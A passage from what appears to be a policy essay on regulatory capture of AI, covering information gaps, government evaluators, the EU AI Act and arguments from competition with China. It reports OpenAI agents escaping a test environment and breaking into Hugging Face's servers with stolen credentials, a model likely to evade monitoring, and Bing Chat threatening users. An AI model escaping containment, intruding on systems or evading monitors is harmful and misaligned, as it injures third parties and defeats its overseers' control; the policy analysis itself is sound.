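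With b = 0.1, the average strictness is 0.5, the same as the average danger, so the company doesn't fool the regulator on average. The rules are too strict for some models and too weak for others, which hurts the company as well as the regulator, because both would prefer a rule that followed the danger closely. The knowledge gap alone therefore doesn't produce corrosive capture in this model. For rules to be too weak overall, something else has to go wrong. The regulator might underestimate b, for example, or be unable to act without proof that only the company has.

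Crawford and Sobel take b as given, so the claim that competition raises it is an interpretation. It is plausible because a rule that delays a release by two months costs a company more if a rival would take its customers in the meantime. If racing raised b from 0.1 to 0.2, the company's advice would reduce the regulator's loss by 27% instead of 63%, even though the company knew just as much. The effect should be smaller for a rule that slows every rival equally, because such a rule costs each company less.

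### When rivals expose one another

Competition can also help regulators learn what companies know. Suppose companies A and B both know that a proposed safety test misses a dangerous ability. If A would gain from the weak test and B would lose, B has a reason to point out the flaw. The regulator doesn't have to trust either company if B can demonstrate the flaw. But if both companies would gain from the weak test, neither has a reason to tell the regulator.

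Regulators can therefore expect better information on subjects where AI companies disagree, such as chip exports and safety rules for frontier models, than on subjects where they agree, such as copyright. Even then, rivals can only provide information they have. Anthropic's researchers can probably judge whether a test in a draft bill would work, but they can't tell Congress what OpenAI found when it tested an unreleased model.

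### Whether companies bury regulators in information

A company can also gain influence by supplying too much information. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, called this "information capture" in 2010. When an American agency proposes a rule, it has to invite and consider public comments, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important objection. A company with a large legal budget can therefore submit hundreds of pages of technical material that the agency has to work through. Groups with less money can't keep up, and some stop taking part.

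Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested part of this idea. They collected comments on 40 AI-related federal dockets, each the file for a proposed rule or a request for information. After removing very short comments, attached reports and near-copies from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations, then compared groups of commenters while holding comment length constant.

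| Who wrote the comment | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Business | 1.00 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

By this estimate, a business comment of typical length had about four citations, while one of the same length from a university or civil society group had more than nine. Businesses mostly cited websites, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They add that businesses' thin evidence fits badly with their calls for evidence-based policy.

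The result is good evidence against the claim that AI companies overwhelm agencies with references, but weaker evidence against Wagner's theory, which concerns the total volume of material. In the study's model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a university's would have about as many citations. The attached reports that the researchers removed could also have added to an agency's workload, although the extra attachments they checked were mostly duplicates and background material. Trade associations, many of which speak for businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did.

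The study also can't show whether the comments changed any rules. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. But they cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

More importantly, citations measure the use of published knowledge, and the knowledge gap in frontier AI comes from what companies don't publish. A company can write "our internal tests found no serious risk" without citing anything, and no university can check the claim. For regulators of frontier AI, a lack of facts about a few unreleased models is probably a bigger problem than an excess of citations.

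### How racing widens the gap

In the race models, companies distrust one another because they can't see their rivals' progress. Hidden progress also leaves regulators a generation behind. A regulator that can test only public AI models won't see the systems a company is using to automate its research.

The attack on Hugging Face showed how much the government depends on companies to report such dangers. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. In a letter that month, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its co-signatories credited OpenAI with reporting the attack diligently, but said the incident had made clear that the government had only "a limited view" of what frontier models could do.

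Members of Congress then had to ask OpenAI for the facts. In an August letter, Representative Casar's office noted that the company had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs. OpenAI replied, but Casar complained that it had not supplied the information requested. In a letter on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when OpenAI learned that its agents might have used other websites to coordinate, and why it hadn't disclosed this. Researchers had suggested that OpenAI knew about one of these websites, a hijacked German site, by June.

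These letters give one side of a dispute, and OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate the attack and let it publish a detailed report. But an individual member of Congress can't force a company to answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, though it has to know roughly what to ask for.

Fast releases make evaluations outdated sooner. If a regulator needs four months to test a model and the company releases a new one every three, the regulator's findings will always describe an old model. Racing also gives companies a respectable reason for secrecy, because details that would help a regulator might also help a rival. Anthropic gave this reason when it redacted evidence from METR's assessment. A regulator can promise confidentiality, but the company then has to trust the regulator's security and staff, who might later work for a competitor.

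Governments struggle to close the gap by hiring experts because AI companies pay more. The ordinary American federal pay scale ends a little below $200,000 a year, and leading AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times as much. The harder the companies race, the more a good researcher is worth to them. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, before joining OpenAI. Such moves can improve safety work inside a company, but they take experience away from the organisations that check companies' claims.

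Racing could also reduce what companies know about their own models. Developers can now catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. According to Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI has acknowledged that its Astra model will be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring. If a design makes models more capable but hides their reasoning, a company that rejects it while its competitors adopt it may fall behind. Logs from models built this way would contain less of what an inspector needs, even if the inspector had full access.

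### What government evaluators can see

The main American body is a small division of the Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The AI campaign groups spent about $23 million on Alex Bores's primary in New York, more than twice CAISSI's annual budget.

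The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

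Critics of that arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings in deference to the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money. Suppression would count as capture only if the industry had helped cause it. An administration that wants rapid AI development might suppress bad news without any prompting from companies.

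The centre sees what companies agree to show it. Under President Biden, leading companies volunteered to share details of their models with it. President Trump's accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance.

The centre also relies on industry to build some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures how much a model could help a novice with work that has both harmless and dangerous uses. The government chose the subject, and the company Scale AI supplied much of the test-building expertise. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

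The test usefully showed that models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. But the partners announced their agreement in February 2025 and didn't publish this first benchmark until October 2026, 20 months later. Scale also isn't disinterested, since Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. That doesn't mean the test favours Meta, but a government with more experts of its own wouldn't have to wonder whether it does.

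OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. If OpenAI simply wanted to keep the government ignorant, it would probably not support the centre. In the advice model, a company gains when a trustworthy inspector can confirm what it says. But a company might also support a testing centre because it prefers one to a regulator that can block a release.

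The UK AI Security Institute has far more money. The Associated Press's comparison implies a budget of about $80 million a year, and the institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. But no British law requires companies to give it access to their models, so it relies on their agreement. It may therefore hesitate to publish a finding that could lead a company to withhold its next model.

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they work on all of AI policy, including frontier models. They can demand the right documents only if they know enough about a company's work to identify them.

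### The OpenAI dismissals

Outsiders learn much of what they know about unreleased models from company employees who talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, and the two sides disagree about whether such conversations were part of the reason. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

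OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but published no details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It later said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

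Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in separate posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

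All three denied leaking a story about Astra to the press. They feared that their dismissal would frighten their former colleagues and give OpenAI an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute, because the company holds most of the evidence. Both accounts may be partly true. A company can have good reasons to discipline employees who break its rules on sharing valuable secrets, but the researchers say some of those rules were still being written during the investigation. Even if OpenAI was justified in all three cases, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because those employees don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong.

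The researchers' fears have partly come true, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI used the dismissals as an excuse. On 16 November the company announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside it (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR therefore kept its role, but the access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised independent evaluators in September.

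The terms differ between the organisations. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

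OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo also won the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable because readers of its reports will know what it couldn't see.

Competition helped produce even this limited access. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman made his promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic. A rival's openness can therefore push a company to disclose more. But this pressure seems to have done more to produce the promise than to improve its terms, perhaps because the public notices a promise of access more readily than a restriction on whom an assessor may talk to.

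### Waiting for more evidence

Opponents of a safety rule often argue that the government should first gather more evidence of the danger. This can be sound advice because early technology laws may lock in mistakes, as Dickinson warns. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from very advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. In 2024, 17 researchers proposed that policies involving heavy commitments should meet a high standard of evidence.

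Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and a record of safe operation is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

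Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for evidence with campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which demanded more research in order to delay regulation. They note that five of the 17 researchers, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had business affiliations that their article didn't disclose. The article was later updated with a general note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

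The comparison with tobacco is a warning about motives, but it doesn't show that sceptics of AI regulation are wrong. The congressional testimony that Casper and colleagues quote is from 1965, after the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe. An affiliation with a company is a good reason to check someone's argument carefully, but not to reject it.

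Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they go about it. Similarly, a ban on a food ingredient limits what companies may sell, while a requirement to print nutrition facts mainly produces information. They accept that a poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt reporting requirements sooner, since these would supply the missing knowledge.

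They list 15 such measures, including registering frontier models, publishing risk assessments, admitting independent assessors, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Without these duties, a company may avoid even writing a danger down, because opponents could use the record in court. Several large developers have already promised to take some of these steps, which weakens the objection that they would cost too much. Companies have more reason to fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to mean.

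An extension of the advice model shows how a demand for proof can weaken rules. Suppose b is 0.3, so the company can't credibly convey anything and the regulator always chooses a strictness of 0.5. Now suppose the law forbids any rule unless the company concedes that the danger is high. The company would concede this only if the danger was above about 0.73, because below that it would prefer no rule to a strict one. The average strictness would fall from 0.5 to 0.23, and the regulator's expected loss would be about 60% higher than if it had ignored the company.

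This result assumes that a rule that is too strict is no worse than one that is too weak by the same amount. If a premature rule would do more damage or be harder to reverse, waiting would look better. Evidence from outside the company would also change the result, so a demand for proof does less harm if the regulator can run its own tests.

A company's demand for more evidence is therefore easier to trust if the company also supports measures that would produce that evidence. A company that opposes a limit on model releases because the danger is uncertain, but supports mandatory incident reports and outside testing, is behaving as a cautious company would. If it opposes those measures too, it is asking the government to wait for facts that it can keep to itself. The argument from missing evidence has also weakened since 2024, because the Hugging Face attack was a real case of AI agents escaping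 a test and breaking into another company's systems.

Reporting duties could still fail if regulators don't have time to read the reports. If Congress required every frontier developer to file all the documents that Casper and colleagues propose, and the office receiving them had a budget of $10 million a year, companies could comply by submitting thousands of pages that its staff couldn't check. The law would then create the overload that Wagner described.

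## Competition between countries as an argument against rules

A company that opposes a safety rule because it expects to lose customers is asking the government to protect its profits. If the company instead says the rule would make the country lose its lead over China, it is describing the same loss, but officials responsible for defence and economic growth now have their own reason to oppose the rule. In the news articles that Birhane and colleagues studied, the national interest was one of the three most common justifications for light regulation.

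Technology companies used the argument before anyone proposed safety rules for frontier AI. In April 2018, a photographer took a picture of Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing. If senators suggested breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies.

### The argument at its strongest

The argument has three premises:

- Safety rules noticeably slow the companies that have to follow them.
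- China won't slow down in response.
- A lead in AI matters for national security.

If all three are true, a national safety law leaves a large gap. It binds every American company equally, so none loses ground to another, but the United States slows down while other countries do not. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could accept this argument, since a careful country that falls behind may have no say in how a careless one uses the technology.

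Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a strong case that a country's lead in AI matters. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, because a country could assign millions of virtual experts to strategy, weapons research or intelligence. He compares a country with such AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

Even if the three premises are true, a rule that shrinks the lead could still be worth having if it prevented enough harm. Opponents therefore also have to show that shrinking the lead would do more harm than the rule would prevent, and they rarely try to estimate either.

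### How much a rule would cut the lead

The research group Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The best Chinese models are still some months behind. The table below starts with a seven-month American lead and assumes that China keeps advancing as fast as American companies would without the rule. The sizes of the slowdowns are invented.

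| Effect of the rule on American companies | Effect on a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| Reporting duties slow progress by 1% | It would take 58 years to disappear |
| Safety tests delay each release by a month | It falls to six months and stays there |
| A speed limit halves progress | It disappears in 14 months |

The argument is therefore weak against reporting duties and fairly weak against short tests, but strong against a speed limit that only one country adopts. Yet a speed limit reduces the danger most in Gan's race model. The argument's strength against Amodei's own testing proposal is somewhere in between, because the proposal would let the government block a model that presents unacceptable risks, which could delay a company by much more than a month.

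Some safety rules protect the American lead in AI. Amodei would require frontier developers to meet strong security standards for their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A country that stole the weights of the best American model could catch up at once, so a law that forced careless companies to improve their security could help the United States more than the resulting delay would hurt it.

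Slowing the leader may also slow its rivals, because they learn from its published research and its models' outputs. If half of China's progress depended on American progress, a rule that halved American speed would cut Chinese speed by a quarter. The American lead would then last 28 months, instead of the 14 it would last if China didn't slow down.

### Whether China would slow down

China already regulates AI companies, in one respect more strictly than the United States does. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies generally need to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public. Regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025. No American statute requires this kind of clearance.

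DeepSeek became a serious competitor while these rules were in force, so it is hard to claim that any check before release would cripple an AI industry. But the rules mainly concern what a chatbot tells the public, including about politics. They don't cover models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they are poor evidence that China would restrain research on dangerous capabilities.

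The two governments have begun to discuss AI but have put little in writing. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

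US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. By contrast, when President Biden met Xi in November 2024, both governments' published accounts affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

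Nothing the two governments have announced would slow a company in either country, so it is reasonable to doubt that China would match an American limit on the pace of AI development today. But the talks weaken the claim that it never would. That claim can also be self-fulfilling, because if each government treats the other's refusal as certain, neither has much reason to make an offer that would test that assumption.

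The United States can also try to slow China without an agreement. Amodei credits export controls on advanced chips with much of the American lead and wants to tighten them. Tighter controls would leave more time for safety testing in the United States, though they would also suit Anthropic's business. Amodei accepts two of the three premises, that the lead matters and that rivals may not cooperate, and still asks for binding rules, so fear of China doesn't by itself determine what the rules should be.

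### What a few months are worth

A seven-month lead is much shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison, but it could become more valuable as AI speeds up AI research. In Anthropic's example, growth is 9-fold in a normal year and 81-fold at double speed, so seven months would equal about 3.6-fold growth at normal speed and about 13-fold at double speed. This is probably the best reason to worry about a short delay. It is also a reason to want more testing, since each new model would differ more from the last one anyone had examined.

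A lead in AI helps national security only if the country can control the AI it has built. Agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face, which has offices in New York, and China was not involved. A government that gives up safety tests to protect its lead might get a stronger military tool or a system that its own companies can't contain.

The leading country can also use part of its lead for safety. A month of testing would shorten a seven-month lead to six months. One of the main reasons to want a careful country in front is that its lead gives it extra time to make AI safe, but the United States gets no such time if it would never accept even a month's delay.

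### Who brought the argument to Washington

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. Several companies wrote about competition with China but drew different conclusions from it.

| Company | What it wanted, in view of the competition with China |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation, and freedom to train on copyrighted material |
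| Google | Less emphasis on risk, and export rules that burden American cloud companies less |
| Meta | Support for openly published models |
| Anthropic | Tighter chip export controls, and government testing of models for security risks |

Each company's conclusion suited its business. OpenAI warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American ones couldn't. That may be partly true, but giving American developers the same access would also have spared OpenAI from paying a great deal for copyright licences.

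The administration had acted on its basic view before the companies submitted these comments, so that view can't have come from them. On his first day in office, Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he ordered officials to write a plan for keeping America dominant in AI. The request for comments came two weeks after that. The plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, criticised red tape, as the administration's earlier orders had. It also told the government's AI testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, which was closer to what Anthropic had asked for.

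The companies could still have influenced the government earlier. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States. The commission's chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. But officials had reason to worry even without the companies' influence, because China had announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

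Companies have also changed how they use the argument. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that the government license the most capable models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. By then OpenAI faced stronger competition at home and from DeepSeek, and a president who disliked regulation. The change fits the theory that racing makes companies less willing to accept rules, but OpenAI may simply have been adapting to the new government.

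The most likely explanation is that both sides feared China and that companies worked out which rules this fear should count against. This gives the companies some responsibility for the details of policy. It is weak evidence that they captured the policy as a whole, because an administration that already wanted fast development would probably have rejected binding safety rules anyway. The administration has since shifted slightly. Amodei welcomes an executive order on AI as an incremental step towards a larger government role, though he wants much more.

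### What the EU requires of frontier developers

Europe is behind in AI, so its leaders make a different version of the argument. They fear that regulation will stop European companies from catching up with American and Chinese ones.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for models and for the ways people use AI. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

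Governments used the competitiveness argument against these duties before the law was finished. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for such models with codes of conduct. France wanted to protect Mistral, whose adviser Cédric O had been the country's digital minister. This is a clearer case of possible industry influence than the American one, because a particular company stood to benefit and had a former minister to argue for it. The attempt mostly failed, since the final law kept binding duties. A few months later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended it as Europe's alternative to the American companies.

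The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face became public just before that year ended. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company blog post.

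### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a code explaining how developers could meet them. Developers, researchers and campaign groups commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version appeared in July.

Birhane and colleagues say the code was weakened at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The third draft, for example, no longer required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and instead listed it as a risk they could consider. Developers still had to assess four other risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The final code also normally requires tests by outside evaluators, though a company can avoid them if its model is similar to one already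 shown to be safe or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The drafting therefore weakened protection against social harms more than against catastrophes.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, blamed intensive lobbying. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes their finding that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process". Better access makes influence more likely, but it doesn't show which changes the companies caused.

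Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU’s AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the full signatories. It does not list DeepSeek or Alibaba.

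A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. A company that signs can use the code to show compliance, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This may explain why most of the leading American companies signed even though Meta didn't. They had to meet the underlying duties anyway, so signing added little to their obligations and gave Meta little advantage over them. The American government nevertheless accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

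### How the Digital Omnibus delayed part of the Act

The Act also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit, or controlling safety functions in machines and medical devices. The main duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

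| Provision | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026, unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 December 2026, four months late |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, 16 months late |
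| Duties for high-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2028, a year late |

The final law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), gives mainly practical reasons for the delay. Technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, weren't ready, and many countries hadn't set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The two institutions argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their contact point for enforcement was, though the deadline was August 2025. The EU would have had trouble starting on time even if no company had objected.

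But competitiveness was also part of the case. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) traces the proposal to the Commission's wider effort to reduce burdens on business. That effort drew on a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who warned that heavy regulation could hold European companies back. The Commission didn't assess the impact of the AI proposal separately, because it considered the changes technical.

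The Commission's own estimate makes the competitiveness argument look fairly weak. It expected its proposal to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, or a little under €1 for each EU resident. More than half of this would have come from dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. The estimate doesn't include products that companies might have launched sooner, but the administrative savings are too small to explain why Europe trails the United States in frontier AI.

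### Who asked for the European delay

EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in regulation in November 2024 (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), before the campaign over the AI Act became prominent. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, whose members include the largest American technology companies, says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it has led industry's calls to simplify the Act since early 2025.

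Governments and companies then asked for a delay. On 5 June 2025 Poland suggested a pause, and the Czech Republic wanted one of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* (2025). About a month later, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They warned that the Act could stop Europe from keeping pace with China and the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). The next day, IAPP reports, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period. Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

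Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares that proposal with lobbying papers and finds many similarities. Meta, for example, had asked for a pause so that the EU wouldn't fall behind "in the global AI race". The groups also report that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying grew from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million.

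Similar texts are weak evidence that one caused the other, because late standards would give both companies and officials a reason to want a delay. Cases where industry asked for something the Commission or the legislators didn't want are more informative.

| What industry groups asked for | What the Commission proposed | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| A two-year pause in the duties for general-purpose models | No pause | No pause |
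| High-risk duties to start at least a year after standards were ready | Six or 12 months after standards or other support, with final deadlines | The final deadlines, whether or not standards are ready |
| No registration of systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | No registration | Simpler registration |
| An extra year to mark AI-generated content | Six months | Four months |

Industry got more from the Commission than from the legislators, who restored some protections that campaign groups had defended. Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

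The delay is a plausible but unproven case of corrosive capture. Companies probably helped cause it, since the Commission changed its mind after months of lobbying. But some governments also wanted it, and the missing standards and authorities were real problems. The delay may or may not have harmed the public. People whom a hiring system treats unfairly will wait longer for protection, but rules without standards or working regulators might not have protected them well.

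The Omnibus would be a poor example of frontier developers escaping safety rules. *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (The Sun Malaysia, 2025) reports that the executives' letter asked for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models as well as the high-risk duties. The executives did not get the pause for general-purpose models, and the Omnibus even gave the AI Office more authority over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model.

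The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The office's capacity may limit it more than its legal powers do. When enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

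### When governments compete for AI companies

Governments also compete for AI companies' offices, data centres and tax payments. How much this weakens safety rules depends on whether the rules apply to companies based in a country or to any company that sells there.

A hypothetical company earns 100 a year, 20 of it from Europe, and faces a safety rule that costs it 3 a year. If the rule applies only to companies that train models in Europe, the company can avoid it by moving its work elsewhere. This is worthwhile if moving costs less than 3 a year, and European governments then have a reason to weaken the rule. If the rule applies to every company that sells in Europe, moving saves nothing, because the company would have to give up 20 in sales to avoid the cost of 3.

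The AI Act applies to any company that sells in Europe, wherever it is based, so Mistral can't lose European customers to an exempt American company. This undermines the claim that the Act handicaps European developers at home, though a fixed compliance cost may still burden a smaller company like Mistral more. The claim is stronger for sales outside Europe, where a European company may have costs that some competitors don't.

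A company's threat to leave a market is most credible when it earns little from the product there. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next openly published models that could process images, because it considered European regulators too unpredictable. Meta gives these models away, so it lost little direct revenue. European businesses lost access to a free product, which gave them a reason to complain about regulation on Meta's behalf.

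Governments may weaken or delay rules without such a threat. Birhane and colleagues report that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies. In Britain, the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but its government then delayed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding it back partly to align with the Trump administration and partly because they feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. If that is right, the companies benefited from a delay they may not have had to ask for, and this would be capture only if their influence had helped create the fear.

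## Whether leading companies seek strict rules to keep rivals out

Some critics believe that the leading AI companies want more rules, and they accuse Anthropic in particular of asking for strict safety rules because it can afford to comply and many of its competitors can't. They are describing classic regulatory capture, the kind Stigler described in airlines and trucking. Governments that delay AI rules to attract companies assume the opposite, that the companies want fewer rules.

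### The accusation

In October 2025 David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Clark found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

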